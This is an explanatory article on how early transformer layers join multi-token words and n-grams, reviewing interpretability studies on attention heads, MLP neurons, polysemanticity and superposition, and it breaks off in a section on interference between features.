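# How early transformer layers represent n-grams and multi-token words across many neurons

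## What does a model have to do when a word is split into several tokens?

Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, receive text as tokens. A token is a unit of text, such as a word or a piece of one, from a vocabulary that engineers fix before training. The pieces often mean something quite different from the whole, so the model has to join them into one internal representation of the word, phrase or name they spell. Researchers call this detokenization, and since 2022 they have gathered evidence that it happens in the early layers. The work seems to be spread across many neurons, each of which also responds to unrelated phrases. Researchers don't yet know how the joining works or whether spreading it across neurons amounts to superposition, the representation of more features than there are neurons.

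*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of tokens that don't carry the meaning of the whole. "Social security" reaches a model as two tokens, and neither "social" nor "security" alone has much to do with pensions. "Harvard" is a single token when a space comes before it, but without the space the tokenizer splits it into "Har" and "vard", which mean nothing. Names are harder, because their parts are words in their own right and belong to many people. "Michael Jordan" shares one token with Michael Smith and the other with Keith Jordan and the River Jordan.

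An n-gram is a particular sequence of n consecutive tokens, and a bigram is an n-gram of two tokens. "Social security" is also a compound word, which here means a phrase whose meaning differs from that of its separate words.

### What each part of the network has to work with

The model first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, from a lookup table with one entry per token, so "Jordan" starts out as the same vector in every text. Each position then carries a running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

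Attention layers move information between positions. An attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in such a layer, reads from the stream at one token and writes to the stream at another. The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, handles each position separately and never looks sideways. Leaving attention aside, Gurnee and colleagues write the stream at position $t$ after the MLP of layer $\ell$ as

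$$h_t^{(\ell)} = h_t^{(\ell-1)} + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma\!\left(h_t^{(\ell-1)}\right) + b_{fc}\right) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

The function $\gamma$ normalizes the incoming vector. Each row of $W_{fc}$ holds one neuron's input weights, and $b_{fc}$ holds the neurons' biases. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ then acts on each of the resulting numbers separately. The outputs are the neurons' activations, and "neuron" has only this meaning from here on. $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns the activations into a vector of the stream's width, which the layer adds to the stream.

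The largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, from the open Pythia family, has 6.9 billion parameters. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and each of its 32 MLP layers has 16,384 neurons, for a total of 524,288. The smallest model has 70 million parameters, a residual stream of 512 dimensions, and 12,288 neurons in total.

In "Michael Jordan", the vector at "Michael" starts out identical to the one in "Michael Smith". It stays identical in every layer because attention in these models only moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at "Jordan" starts out identical to the one in "Keith Jordan", so neither token embedding identifies the basketball player. The model can only combine the two names at "Jordan", after an attention head has copied information about "Michael" there.

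### Why joining takes an AND

After copying, the stream at "Jordan" contains the sum of two vectors, one for the previous token and one for the current token. Together they identify the man, so it might seem that a later layer could read off his sport without further processing.

It can't, at least not linearly. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, whose field tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks, set out the difficulty in a series of posts in 2023 on how a Pythia model recalls which sport an athlete plays. A linear readout of a sum is itself a sum, so any linear score for "plays basketball" must have the form $a(\text{first name}) + b(\text{surname})$. Suppose Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, score above some threshold $\theta$:

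$$a(\text{Michael}) + b(\text{Jordan}) > \theta, \qquad a(\text{Tim}) + b(\text{Duncan}) > \theta$$

Add the two inequalities and regroup the terms:

$$\big[a(\text{Michael}) + b(\text{Duncan})\big] + \big[a(\text{Tim}) + b(\text{Jordan})\big] > 2\theta$$

At least one of the brackets must exceed $\theta$, so whatever its weights, the readout also classifies Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan as a basketball player. Similarly, the first name "Michael" alone raises Michael Smith's basketball score.

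What the model needs is a response to the combination that the parts do not produce separately, and for that it needs the nonlinearity. The simplest version uses the function ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Let $x$ be 1 if the previous token is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the current token is "Jordan". A neuron with an input weight of 1 on each, and a bias of −1, computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$:

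| Text | x | y | x + y − 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keith Smith | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This is a logical AND, because the bias cancels exactly what a single matching token contributes. Pythia uses GELU, a smoother function, instead of ReLU. With the same weights, the four activations are about −0.16, 0, 0 and 0.84. These only approximate an AND, but multiplying the weights and the bias by five makes the error negligible. The DeepMind team also treats GELU as a "soft ReLU" that can implement the AND gate reasonably well.

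When the neuron activates, its output weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. This could be a vector meaning "this is Michael Jordan", but it could also include facts about the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a neuron for "Eiffel Tower" could write "is in Paris" at the same time as "is the Eiffel Tower", so the model would recognize the phrase and recall a fact about it in one operation.

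A network with one such neuron for every phrase would be easy to study, but it would quickly run out of neurons, so phrases have to share them.

### Three terms that are easy to confuse

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the presence of "social security", though the field has no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues include only properties that most humans would recognize, a restriction that reflects the researchers' convenience more than a fact about networks.

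A polysemantic neuron activates for several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to dice and poetry is polysemantic, but one that responds to knives, forks and spoons is not, because these are all cutlery. Gurnee and colleagues concede that no one has an objective test for whether features are unrelated. A feature has a distributed representation when a combination of neurons represents it and no single neuron does so alone.

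Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, or that a vector space holds more features than it has dimensions. One can establish that a neuron is polysemantic by examining that neuron, and that a feature is distributed across neurons by examining that feature, but superposition depends on how many features the whole layer represents.

Neurons can be polysemantic, and features can be distributed across them, without superposition. Suppose phrase A produces the activations (2, 1) in two neurons and phrase B produces (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both phrases, so both are polysemantic, and each phrase is distributed across both neurons. Yet if the activations are $n_1$ and $n_2$, the expression $(2n_1 - n_2)/3$ equals 1 when A is present and 0 when it is absent, and $(2n_2 - n_1)/3$ does the same for B. Both stay exact even if A and B occur together. The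 two features do not align with individual neurons, but two neurons are enough to represent them without interference.

A representation can also be distributed across several neurons that each have one plain meaning. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that the old term "distributed representation" covers two separate ideas, composition and superposition, which behave differently when a network has to generalize. In an example of composition from Gurnee and colleagues, a model may well represent "living female soccer player" with three neurons together, one for living people, one for women and one for soccer.

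In an example of superposition proper, four neurons represent six phrases, and each phrase activates a different pair of neurons. "Social security" activates neurons 1 and 2, "credit card" activates 1 and 3, "prime factors" activates 3 and 4, and the other three phrases activate the remaining pairs. Each neuron therefore responds to three phrases. A later layer can still detect "social security" with $\mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$, the same AND as before, because any other phrase activates at most one of the two neurons. Errors occur when two phrases are present at once. For example, "social security" and "prime factors" together activate all four neurons, so the detectors for all six phrases respond. Errors that arise because features share neurons or directions are called interference.

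Superposition does not require each feature to be distributed across several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Together they represent 200 features, each with a single neuron. Other parts of the model would use the context to determine which of a neuron's two meanings applies.

If a layer responds to more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But finding polysemantic neurons, however many there are, does not prove that the layer has more features than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, could trace polysemanticity to superposition because they built a toy model in which they controlled the features. Nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model, so the claim that they outnumber the neurons has to rest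 on argument.

Superposition also takes two forms, depending on whether a network stores features or computes them. The residual stream mostly stores features that earlier layers have computed, keeping them readable for later layers, and it has relatively few dimensions to do this with. Elhage and colleagues (2021) estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting compression representational superposition. The interference between two features is then simply the dot product of their directions. Computational superposition occurs if MLP neurons compute more new features than there are neurons, for instance by computing many ANDs with the same few thousand neurons. Here the interference passes through the nonlinearity, and Gurnee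 and colleagues say they do not fully understand the result. Detokenization belongs mainly to this second kind, because the model must compute the phrase before it can store it.

### Why individual neurons might mean anything

There is no theoretical reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to correspond to a feature. Apart from normalization, the layers read from and write to the stream linearly, so one could rotate all the vectors in it and apply the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from it without changing the model's outputs. The stream's coordinates are therefore arbitrary, like the choice of axes on a map.

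The function $\sigma$ removes that freedom, because its result depends on the axes along which it acts. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The axes along which ReLU acts are the neurons, and researchers say that the activations have a privileged basis.

Two features on separate MLP neurons each get their own threshold, while two features on the same neuron share one and can interfere with each other. This gives training some reason to align features with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee that they will align. A polysemantic MLP neuron is therefore more surprising than a residual stream coordinate that mixes several features. This is part of the case for superposition, because sharing a neuron must have some benefit that outweighs the interference.

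Contrary to the theory, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023) that the coordinates of the stream carry special significance in practice. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each dimension. So in trained models the stream and the neurons differ in degree, though the argument about $\sigma$ still holds.

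### Where the word "detokenization" comes from

The term goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic that was mostly about something else. Its authors wanted transformers whose neurons people could read. They replaced GELU with a function they called SoLU, which multiplies each input by its softmax weight:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

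Large inputs suppress small ones under this function. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the function weakens features that spread over many neurons. In blinded tests, researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The function raised the share of neurons that passed from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model, which has about 50 billion parameters.

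With these models, the researchers could study the early layers, where they had previously made almost no progress. Many neurons there responded to words or phrases of several tokens. One activated on "ing" when it completed "Trend|ing". Three others responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none responded to the English verb. Others distinguished the character "<" in Python code from the same character in XML or HTML. The researchers concluded that early layers "de-tokenize", turning the tokenizer's artificial units into something closer to meanings. They saw the reverse process near the output, where one neuron activated on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", a step in spelling out "stragglers".

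The researchers called these findings very preliminary, and there are good reasons to take that caveat seriously. The examples came from informal exploration of models they had designed to make neurons look clean. SoLU alone reduced performance so much that a model did about as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. To fix this, they added a normalization step after it, but they came to suspect that the step let other features through as small activations and then scaled them back up. In a later note on the paper, they also became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. The "Trending" neuron may therefore have had many other functions that nobody examined.

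A year later, Gurnee and colleagues tested the idea on ordinary Pythia models, using compound words. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues still describe it as a hypothesis. In their version, early layers map pieces of words to an "inner vocabulary" of more meaningful units. They observe that most of the evidence had come from probes and interventions, which require the researcher to choose in advance which inputs and components to examine.

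## How do early layers combine the pieces of a word?

As with "Michael Jordan", a model can only join all the pieces of a word at the last piece, so if the early layers do this, the result should appear there. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for it in Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. They took words that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they compared the vector at the last piece with every entry in the model's embedding table. The share of words whose closest entry was the intact word began to rise after layer 4 and peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. When they broke words up by adding typos instead, the vector still matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

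A word that the tokenizer always splits has no entry in the table, so Kaplan and colleagues instead inserted the vector from the word's last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may not have these words in its "inner lexicon". Alternatively, the vectors may have represented the words in a form that the model could not use as an input.

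As the whole word becomes readable, its individual tokens become harder to read. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the early layers, with no such drop at other tokens. The effect is clear on average but unreliable for individual words. When the researchers used it to list the words that a model treats as units, they found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in their texts. A linear classifier can also fail because the information has changed form, so "erasure" may be too strong a word.

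Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that removing one layer of a GPT-2 or Pythia model, or swapping two neighbouring layers, usually left 72 to 95% of its prediction accuracy intact, but removing the first layer was catastrophic. They also found that early attention heads concentrate on the previous five tokens more than later heads do. From this and other evidence, they proposed four overlapping stages, the first of which is detokenization. The deletion result only weakly supports a detokenization stage, because the first layer processes every token, whether or not it belongs to a split word. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding.

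### Pairs of words that share a piece

These studies locate the joining in the early layers but don't separate what attention does from what the MLPs do. Busigin and Pinter (2026) designed an experiment to do this in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer represents as a single token each, and ran each word through the model both intact and split in two. The model has nothing to join in the intact run, so what it computes there can serve as the target for the split run.

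Their measure of success is canonicity, the cosine similarity between the two runs' residual streams at layer 30:

$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\!\left(h^{(30)}_{\text{last piece}},\; h^{(30)}_{\text{intact word}}\right)$$

A value of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 30 is the second-to-last. They chose it because the final layer reshapes the stream to predict the next token.

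Canonicity depends heavily on where the word is split. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts almost the same continuations as for the intact word, such as "technology". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the model instead predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" began "draft" or "diet". For the fifth of words with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. Canonicity therefore tracks the model's behaviour well, though a split word with low canonicity could still be usable in some other form.

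Busigin and Pinter then matched successful splits with failed ones that share a piece:

| Shared piece | Successful split | Canonicity | Failed split | Canonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 |
| First | fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 |

They collected more than 6,000 pairs of each type, each with a canonicity difference of at least 0.30. When two words share the last piece, their vectors at that piece start out identical, and only attention can bring in the difference between first pieces such as "po" and "err". When they share the first piece, attention can copy only the same information from it for both words, so the difference starts in the last piece.

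The experiment uses activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run into another to see what it causes. For example, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention layer at "or" from the "po + or" run into the "err + or" run, let the model finish, and measured how close the result at layer 30 came to "poor". They express the effect as the share of the gap that the patch closes:

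$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}$$

Each $c$ is the similarity to the successful member's intact word, "poor" in this example. A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that fully reconstructs "poor" scores 100%.

### Attention brings in the first piece

For pairs that share the last piece, patching the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap, more than patching any other single component. In one set of measurements, the patch raised the average similarity to the successful word from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. The patched run also agreed with the intact word's most likely next token 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%, while the successful split agreed 60.4% of the time. Copying the same activation from an unrelated word raised agreement only to 3.9%.

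Patches in layer 0 had no effect. Llama2-7B's first attention layer can already read the preceding token, but it seems to contribute little to joining the pieces of a word.

Early attention also copies information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the patch on 1,000 two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same adapted measure. This is good evidence that layer 1 attention matters more when the tokens are pieces of one word. However, the control doesn't test compounds such as "social security" separately, and these could behave like "the cat", like "po + or", or somewhere in between.

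Most of the attention effect came from three heads. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the 24% sum of the separate effects.

A head uses vectors called queries and keys to compute how much weight to give each earlier position, and it copies content from those positions in the form of value vectors. In these three heads, almost the whole effect came from the values at the first piece. Patching the queries, keys or attention weights changed very little. The heads seem to attend to the preceding piece in both successful and failed splits, and the outcome seems to depend on the content they copy from it.

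This fits the attention weights that Kaplan and colleagues measured in the same model. In the first two or three layers, the last token of a two-token word attended strongly to the preceding piece, but this attention then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in those early layers, but much less.

The three heads do not produce a complete representation of the word. Their outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, while the other heads averaged −0.01. This similarity is weak but larger than chance would suggest, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016. Splits were more likely to succeed when the similarity was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

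### The MLP combines it with the last piece

When the pairs shared the first piece, patching the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were already nearly identical, with an average similarity of 0.95, so the patch barely changed the vector. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the model can combine "fo + lder" without attention. The result does rule out a general attention signal for "these pieces form a word", because the output was nearly the same in successful and failed splits.

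Patching the output of the layer 1 MLP, however, closed 53% of the gap in these pairs. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention transmits information about the first piece, and the MLP then combines it with the last.

The evidence for the second stage is less direct than for the first. The "fo + od" run contains no trace of "lder", so an MLP output from the "fo + lder" run can close some of the gap just by adding information about "lder", whether or not the MLP has combined it with "fo". The control with an unrelated word, which closed 12% of the gap, doesn't rule this out because the unrelated word generally lacks "lder" too. A better donor would be a word with the same last piece and a different first one, such as "holder" split into "ho" and "lder". If that donor closed much less of the gap than "folder" does, that would show that the MLP's output depends on the combination.

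In pairs that share the last piece, the MLP outputs can differ only because of the first piece. Patching those outputs had the largest effect at layer 2, where it closed 28% of the gap. The MLPs therefore respond to both pieces, but neither type of pair shows whether they compute an AND or add up two separate responses.

Researchers can also test a component by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or some other neutral value. Setting the layer 1 MLP's output to zero at the last piece lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the layer 0 MLP caused a similar drop, while removing any single MLP after layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. So the early MLPs matter most, but none of them is indispensable. Even without the layer 1 MLP, average canonicity was higher than the 0.65 average for the least successful fifth of all splits.

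Kaplan and colleagues had also found that MLPs help combine the pieces. They decoded the vectors that each MLP adds to the stream, and some of these already resembled the whole word a few layers before the stream itself did. When they removed those vectors from split words such as "eat + ing", the share of words they could decode fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random MLP vectors had little effect. Part of this drop follows from the method, because they selected the vectors for resembling the word and then checked whether the stream still resembled it.

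Their second test avoids this circularity. They split country names and asked the model for the capitals. Accuracy was 88% with nothing removed, 74% after removing random additions, and 41% after removing those that resembled the country's name. The model evidently needed the joined name to answer.

The two studies seem to disagree about timing because they measure different things. The decoding results point to layers 3 and later, while the patching results point to layer 1. Decoding requires the vector to resemble an entry in the embedding table, which is a stricter test than patching, where the vector only has to contain enough information for later layers to finish combining the pieces. By the patching standard, the vector at the last token of a two-token word is nearly complete after layer 2, where patching the whole residual stream closes more than 80% of the gap.

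### Does the MLP look words up?

Busigin and Pinter argue that the MLP joins the pieces of a word through a continuous transformation, rather than a dictionary lookup in which it detects a particular word and adds a stored vector for it. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$ and then declined. They saw no threshold, plateau or step, and concluded that this rules out a discrete lookup.

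The conclusion doesn't follow, because they scaled the output after the nonlinearity had acted. By then each neuron has already responded or failed to respond, and scaling only changes the strength of the vector that the neurons jointly add. Imagine a neuron that is a perfect detector for "po + or", with an activation of 1 for that word and 0 for everything else. It adds a vector $v$ to the rest of the stream, $r$. Suppose for simplicity that $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular and equally long, and that the correct representation is $r + v$. The similarity after scaling is then

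$$\cos(r + \alpha v,\; r + v) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The curve rises smoothly to a peak at $\alpha = 1$ and then declines. It has the same general shape as the measured curve, even though the neuron is a pure on-off switch. Llama2-7B uses a gated nonlinearity called SwiGLU instead of GELU, but the same argument applies because the last step of its MLP is also a linear map.

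The experiment provides some evidence about the layers after the MLP. If they responded to its output only above a sharp threshold, the curve might have shown a step, although averaging over many words could have hidden it. Testing the neurons themselves would require varying their input, for instance by gradually changing the attention signal from that of "err" to that of "po" and recording each neuron's activation. Detectors would switch on over a narrow range, while neurons that contribute to many words in proportion to their input would change gradually.

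The position that Busigin and Pinter reject is also stricter than that of Kaplan and colleagues, who call the lexicon "soft". By this they mean that the model may combine several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. A smooth response is compatible with that view.

The patching results don't show how many neurons take part. Busigin and Pinter patched individual attention heads but treated the output of each MLP as a single vector. Ten neurons or ten thousand could produce the same vector, and those neurons could respond only to this word or also to hundreds of unrelated phrases.

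### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter tested words with more pieces by splitting single-token words into as many as six. They paired words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant + ic + ipa + tion" and "part + ic + ipa + tion", and patched the whole residual stream at the last piece, one layer at a time. The patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two pieces, layer 5 for three and layer 6 for six. The third piece therefore adds about three layers, while each later piece adds less than one on average.

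Distance matters as well as length. If three-piece words differ in the middle piece instead of the first, the patch reaches 80% at layer 3 instead of layer 5. This suggests that information from the first piece travels partly through the pieces in between. To test this, Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the vectors at the middle positions with those from the failed run. The tokens at these positions are the same in both runs, so any damage must come from replacing information the positions had picked up from the first piece.

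Each middle position mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. Corrupting all the middle positions at once lowered canonicity at the last piece by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. In five-piece words, the joint damage was 1.6 times the sum of the separate damages, which suggests that the positions can partly compensate for one another. These effects are moderate, so much of the information about the first piece probably reaches the last piece without passing through the middle positions in any one layer.

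*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of what such middle positions contain. The researchers wanted to add words to a model's vocabulary for languages that the tokenizer breaks into many pieces, such as Odia, which takes about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content. They checked both word fragments and whole words, using the test in which a model has to repeat a word from an inserted vector.

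Mehta and colleagues found that, in several languages from English to Gujarati, the model merges the beginning of a word into progressively longer units. They call this merging subword detokenization. In their example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could reproduce "Lay" from the vector at "ay" in the first layer, and "Layla" from the vector at "la" in the fifth.

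The two results fit together well. A position in the middle of a word seems to form a partial word from what precedes it, and later positions can use the information there. But Mehta and colleagues only showed that the partial word is readable. They did not test whether the model needs "Lay" to form "Layla". Busigin and Pinter's corruption experiment shows that middle positions pass information on, but not that this information takes the form of a partial word.

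### Why some models take more layers

Busigin and Pinter repeated the main experiments on twelve models from eight families. In the early layers of every model, attention transmitted information about the first piece, and the MLP layers that mattered most were in the same range or just after it. The number of layers involved varied with positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens.

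GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models add a learned vector for each absolute position to the token embedding. Llama, Pythia, GPT-J and Gemma models use RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. The last three columns below give the layer at which patching the residual stream at the last piece first closes 80% of the gap.

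| Positional encoding | Models | Gap closed at layer 1, two pieces | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 52–83% | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 51% | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | 5 | 2–26% | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The closest comparison is between GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share their training data, tokenizer and type of nonlinearity. GPT-J uses RoPE and reaches 80% at layer 1 for two pieces, while GPT-Neo uses learned position embeddings and reaches it at layer 5. GPT-J is larger, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-410M uses RoPE and needs only three layers. These models also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train the same model twice and change only the position encoding.

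Busigin and Pinter suggest an explanation for the pattern, though they say they have not tested it. With RoPE, a head can pick out the preceding token precisely in one step. A model with learned positions would first have to identify the preceding token from absolute positions, which might take several layers.

What Kamoda and colleagues found in GPT-2 complicates this explanation. They studied the weights of the first attention layer without running the model on any text. The input at each position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, so the score that a head gives to an earlier position $j$ splits into six terms:

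$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ come from the head's weights, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ from the normalization. The first term depends only on which two tokens they are. For the token "iens", one head gave its highest scores among all 50,257 tokens to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", its top three were " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". The head's scores separated the tokens that often come before a given token in real text from all other tokens, with an average AUROC of 0.88 across all tokens, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

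The two terms that depend only on position favoured nearby tokens, so GPT-2's first layer can already attend to tokens that are close and belong together.

This doesn't refute Busigin and Pinter's explanation. Kamoda and colleagues studied the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while the slow models include the two largest versions of GPT-2. A head that favours nearby tokens also may not pick out the preceding one, and even one that attends to the right token may not copy anything useful from it. But if GPT-2's first layer already favours the right tokens, finding them may not be what takes the time. Kamoda and colleagues also note that their analysis doesn't explain how the model avoids joining words that are already complete.

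Lad and colleagues point out that Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the MLP cannot use what attention writes in the same layer. The first MLP therefore depends only on the current token. In these models, the two stages of joining a word's pieces need at least two layers, with attention in one and an MLP in a later one.

### Predicting failure from the early layers

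If the early layers largely decide whether joining succeeds, their activations should reveal the outcome. Busigin and Pinter took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, and computed the difference between the two groups' average vectors at an early layer:

$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

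They then scored new words by how far their vectors extended in this direction. At layer 2 of Llama2-7B, the scores separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. For words in Wikipedia sentences, a direction computed from such sentences reached 0.97. A direction computed from isolated words still reached 0.91 on different words in sentences. When they shuffled the labels, performance fell to chance.

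Across the twelve models, the values ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. They would probably be lower in everyday use, because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of words, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. A single direction that predicts success also does not show how the model represents any particular word.

### Words that have no token of their own

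Measuring canonicity requires comparing the split word with its single-token form, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that have one. This excludes most rare words, technical terms and names, for which joining matters most in practice. The model also saw every test word many times in training, usually as a single token that needed no joining. The decoding results of Kaplan, Feucht, Mehta and their colleagues include words that the tokenizer always splits and suggest a similar process, but nobody has yet separated the effects of attention and the MLPs for these words in the same way.

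In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme form of artificial splitting by giving three models four sets of multiple-choice questions split into single characters. At each layer, they compared the vectors with the embedding table and counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five closest entries at any position. At the best layer, the models recovered 51.1% to 96.8% of the original tokens, depending on the model and the question set.

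Yang and colleagues then tested whether the models use the recovered words. From a chosen layer onwards, they removed the component of the residual stream that points towards each original token at the positions of its characters. Accuracy dropped substantially when they started in the early layers and hardly at all when they started late. In another experiment, they blocked attention between characters of the same token. Blocking it in the first five layers reduced recovery in all three models, and accuracy fell much more when the blocking began in early layers than in later ones. This agrees with the role of early attention in Llama2-7B, with evidence from the models' answers as well as their internal vectors.

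Gemma-2-9B recovers most words early, while Llama-3.2-3B recovers about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Yet in Llama, removing the early quarter does most of the harm.

The share of words a model recovers at its best layer is also a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses when it receives characters. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered at most 53.8% of the tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered at most 69.9% and lost 35.8 points. Within a family, models with stronger early recovery generally lost less accuracy, but they were also larger, so size may explain part of the difference. Yang and colleagues did not identify which heads or neurons recover the words.

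## Why would a model detect many n-grams with the same neurons?

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, allows 2.5 billion different bigrams, while the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters has 524,288 neurons. Most of those bigrams never occur in real text, but the useful ones probably still outnumber the neurons. Gurnee and colleagues make this point using only people's names. They think GPT-3 likely has information about more people than it has neurons, which number about 5 million.

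A model short of neurons has a reason to share them, and n-grams are well suited to sharing. Features that share neurons usually interfere with each other, but n-grams do so much less because each one is rare and is either present or absent. Two different n-grams of the same length also can't end at the same token. "Social security" and "prime factors" can appear in the same sentence, but they end at different positions, and the MLP processes each position separately.

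The exclusion applies only to n-grams of the same length. For example, the trigram "social security number" and the bigram "security number" both end at the same token. An n-gram can also coincide with a broader feature, such as the text being in French.

### Two kinds of interference

Suppose a model represents features A and B as two directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.4. To check for A, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored vector with A's direction. It can then subtract 0.4, apply ReLU and divide by 0.6:

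| Present | Score for A | After subtracting 0.4, ReLU and dividing by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.4 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.4 | 1.67 |

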